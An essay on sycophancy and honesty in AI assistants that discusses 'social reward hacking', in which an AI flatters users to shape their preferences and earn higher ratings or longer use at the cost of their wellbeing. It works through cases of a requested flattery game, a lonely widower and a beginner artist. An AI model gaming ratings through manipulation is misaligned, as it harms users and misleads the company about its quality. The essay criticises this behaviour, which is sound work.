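Engineers usually try to align an AI with what people want by giving it a goal and correcting it with people's feedback. This assumes that people's wants and the way they judge replies stay fixed, but both can change over a long relationship. After six months of compliments, a user may want more of them and may rate a frank reply more harshly than they would have at first. The company would see its ratings rise and conclude that the assistant had improved. Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI to people's goals while allowing for the ways the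 AI and its users influence each other.

Kirk and colleagues call the failure "social reward hacking". An AI uses social cues, such as flattery, to shape what users want or believe, and so earns longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. Nobody has to intend this, and they think it may be most worrying when nobody does. They describe three tensions within a person's own life, each linked to a basic psychological need:

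- **Competence:** whether the AI should satisfy what the user wants now or challenge them for the sake of later growth.
- **Autonomy:** how users can make choices of their own when the AI keeps influencing their preferences.
- **Relatedness:** how to value an AI's company without losing human company.

The proposal improves on the welfare argument by counting a person's wellbeing next year as well as tonight, and on the choice argument by accounting for how products change preferences. Its main weakness is that it leaves these tensions as questions, without saying how to weigh one consideration against another. For example, a person who is miserable tonight might reasonably care more about feeling better now than about next year.

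Autonomy is also hard to measure, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish undue influence from a legitimate change of mind. A friend who gets you to like poetry has also changed your preferences. Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users notice patterns that they "would not reflectively endorse", but the user's reflection may be a product of the relationship. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for five years may sincerely approve of having done so, like Frankfurt's willing addict, who endorses his own addiction. Researchers could partly address this by asking people what they hope for when they start using the chatbot, and asking again after a month without it.

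Flagging unhealthy relationships would also require a company to monitor people's emotional lives for months and judge which ones are going badly, and the company earns money from the heaviest users. A less intrusive version would tell only the user: "This is the eleventh time we've discussed your sister this month. Is it helping?" The user could then decide what to do.

### An evening of flattery

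An accountant who knows how chatbots work has had a dreadful week. She types, "Until midnight, tell me I'm a genius. I know you don't mean it."

The choice argument settles this case in her favour, because she is an adult spending her own evening and she harms nobody. The honesty argument hardly applies, because the compliments deceive no one. They are closer to what Anthropic's constitution calls performative assertions than to sincere ones. Both sides know that performative assertions are not a direct expression of the speaker's views, and the constitution doesn't count them as lies.

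The conflict begins if she steps outside the game, for example by pasting in a letter of resignation at half past eleven and asking whether to send it. If the assistant replies that a genius like her should obviously resign, she may not know whether this is still part of the game, and her job may depend on the answer. Nobody could sensibly read her request for compliments as covering advice about her job. The assistant should therefore drop the act and answer properly, even though midnight is half an hour away.

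We can also infer little from one evening about two hundred. If she came back every night and began to dislike herself for it, Frankfurt's objection would apply. The assistant would then have good reason to ask whether she still wanted this, but if she said yes, the choice would still be hers.

### A lonely person with no other confidant

An 81-year-old widower has outlived his friends, and his daughter phones only at Christmas. He talks to an assistant every evening about his garden and his late wife, and no one in his life knows how he is doing.

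The welfare argument for a warmer assistant is strongest when a user is lonely and has no one else to talk to. A deliberately flat assistant would deprive him of warmth and give him nothing in return. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. That is a fair complaint against a company that tries to keep him lonely, but a weaker reason to make his assistant colder.

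However, his isolation makes agreement more dangerous, because the usual defence of a little flattery, that other people will correct it, doesn't apply to him. If he decides that his daughter never cared about him, he has no friends who might point out that she has three children and a night job. He will hear that there may be another side only if the assistant suggests it.

Welfare and honesty conflict when a user asks, "You'll always be here, won't you?" Saying yes would be comforting, but the company may change or retire the model, and Replika users grieved when their companions changed. The assistant should gently tell the user that it can't promise to always be there. Honesty should take priority here because the user may be arranging their life around the answer.

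What is good for a lonely user tonight may also differ from what is good for him over the year. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to an AI, which could then displace the person's remaining human contact. The assistant can ask about his daughter or mention that the local gardening club meets on Thursdays. If he says he doesn't want to join, it should drop the subject, because he is still entitled to decide how to spend his evenings, and a company that kept pressing him would be treating him as a patient.

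### A beginner who needs undeserved praise

A 40-year-old woman who has taken up drawing uploads her first three portraits and asks the assistant whether they are any good. They are poor. Suppose she will give up tonight unless the assistant calls them good, but if she carries on, she will draw well within two years and be glad she kept going.

The welfare argument supports the lie. The choice argument gives it little support, because she asked sincerely and nothing suggests that she wants a false answer. According to the honesty argument, the assistant should tell her the truth. Stokke discusses a similar case, a standard example of a paternalistic lie, in which a teacher believes that a student's philosophical abilities are poor but tells her they are good, hoping to make her more dedicated.

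Levine's idea of unnecessary harm also counts against lying to someone who is learning to draw. Unlike the bride or groom, who can do nothing useful with bad news on a Friday afternoon, she can learn from being told that the faces she draws are lopsided. People are least willing to excuse a lie when the truth would hurt someone but also teach them something.

The example is also unrealistic because the assistant would have to know that she is about to give up, that no true remark would stop her, and that she will be glad to have continued. In practice it knows none of this, and there is usually something true to say. Perhaps the third portrait is better than the first, or one of the ears is drawn well. The assistant can also tell her that most people's early portraits go wrong in the same place and that she can fix the eyes by measuring the head first.

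Even if nothing true would keep her going, honesty should still decide the case, but only narrowly, because she would give up something she would have loved. The deciding reason is that the assistant can't have one policy for her and another for the beginner who is about to leave a job and pay for art school. A teacher who has known her for years and will see her next drawing on Tuesday might be forgiven a small lie. The learner could also tell the assistant beforehand that she wants only encouragement for the first month. It could then keep quiet about the eyes in her portraits without ever calling the portraits good.
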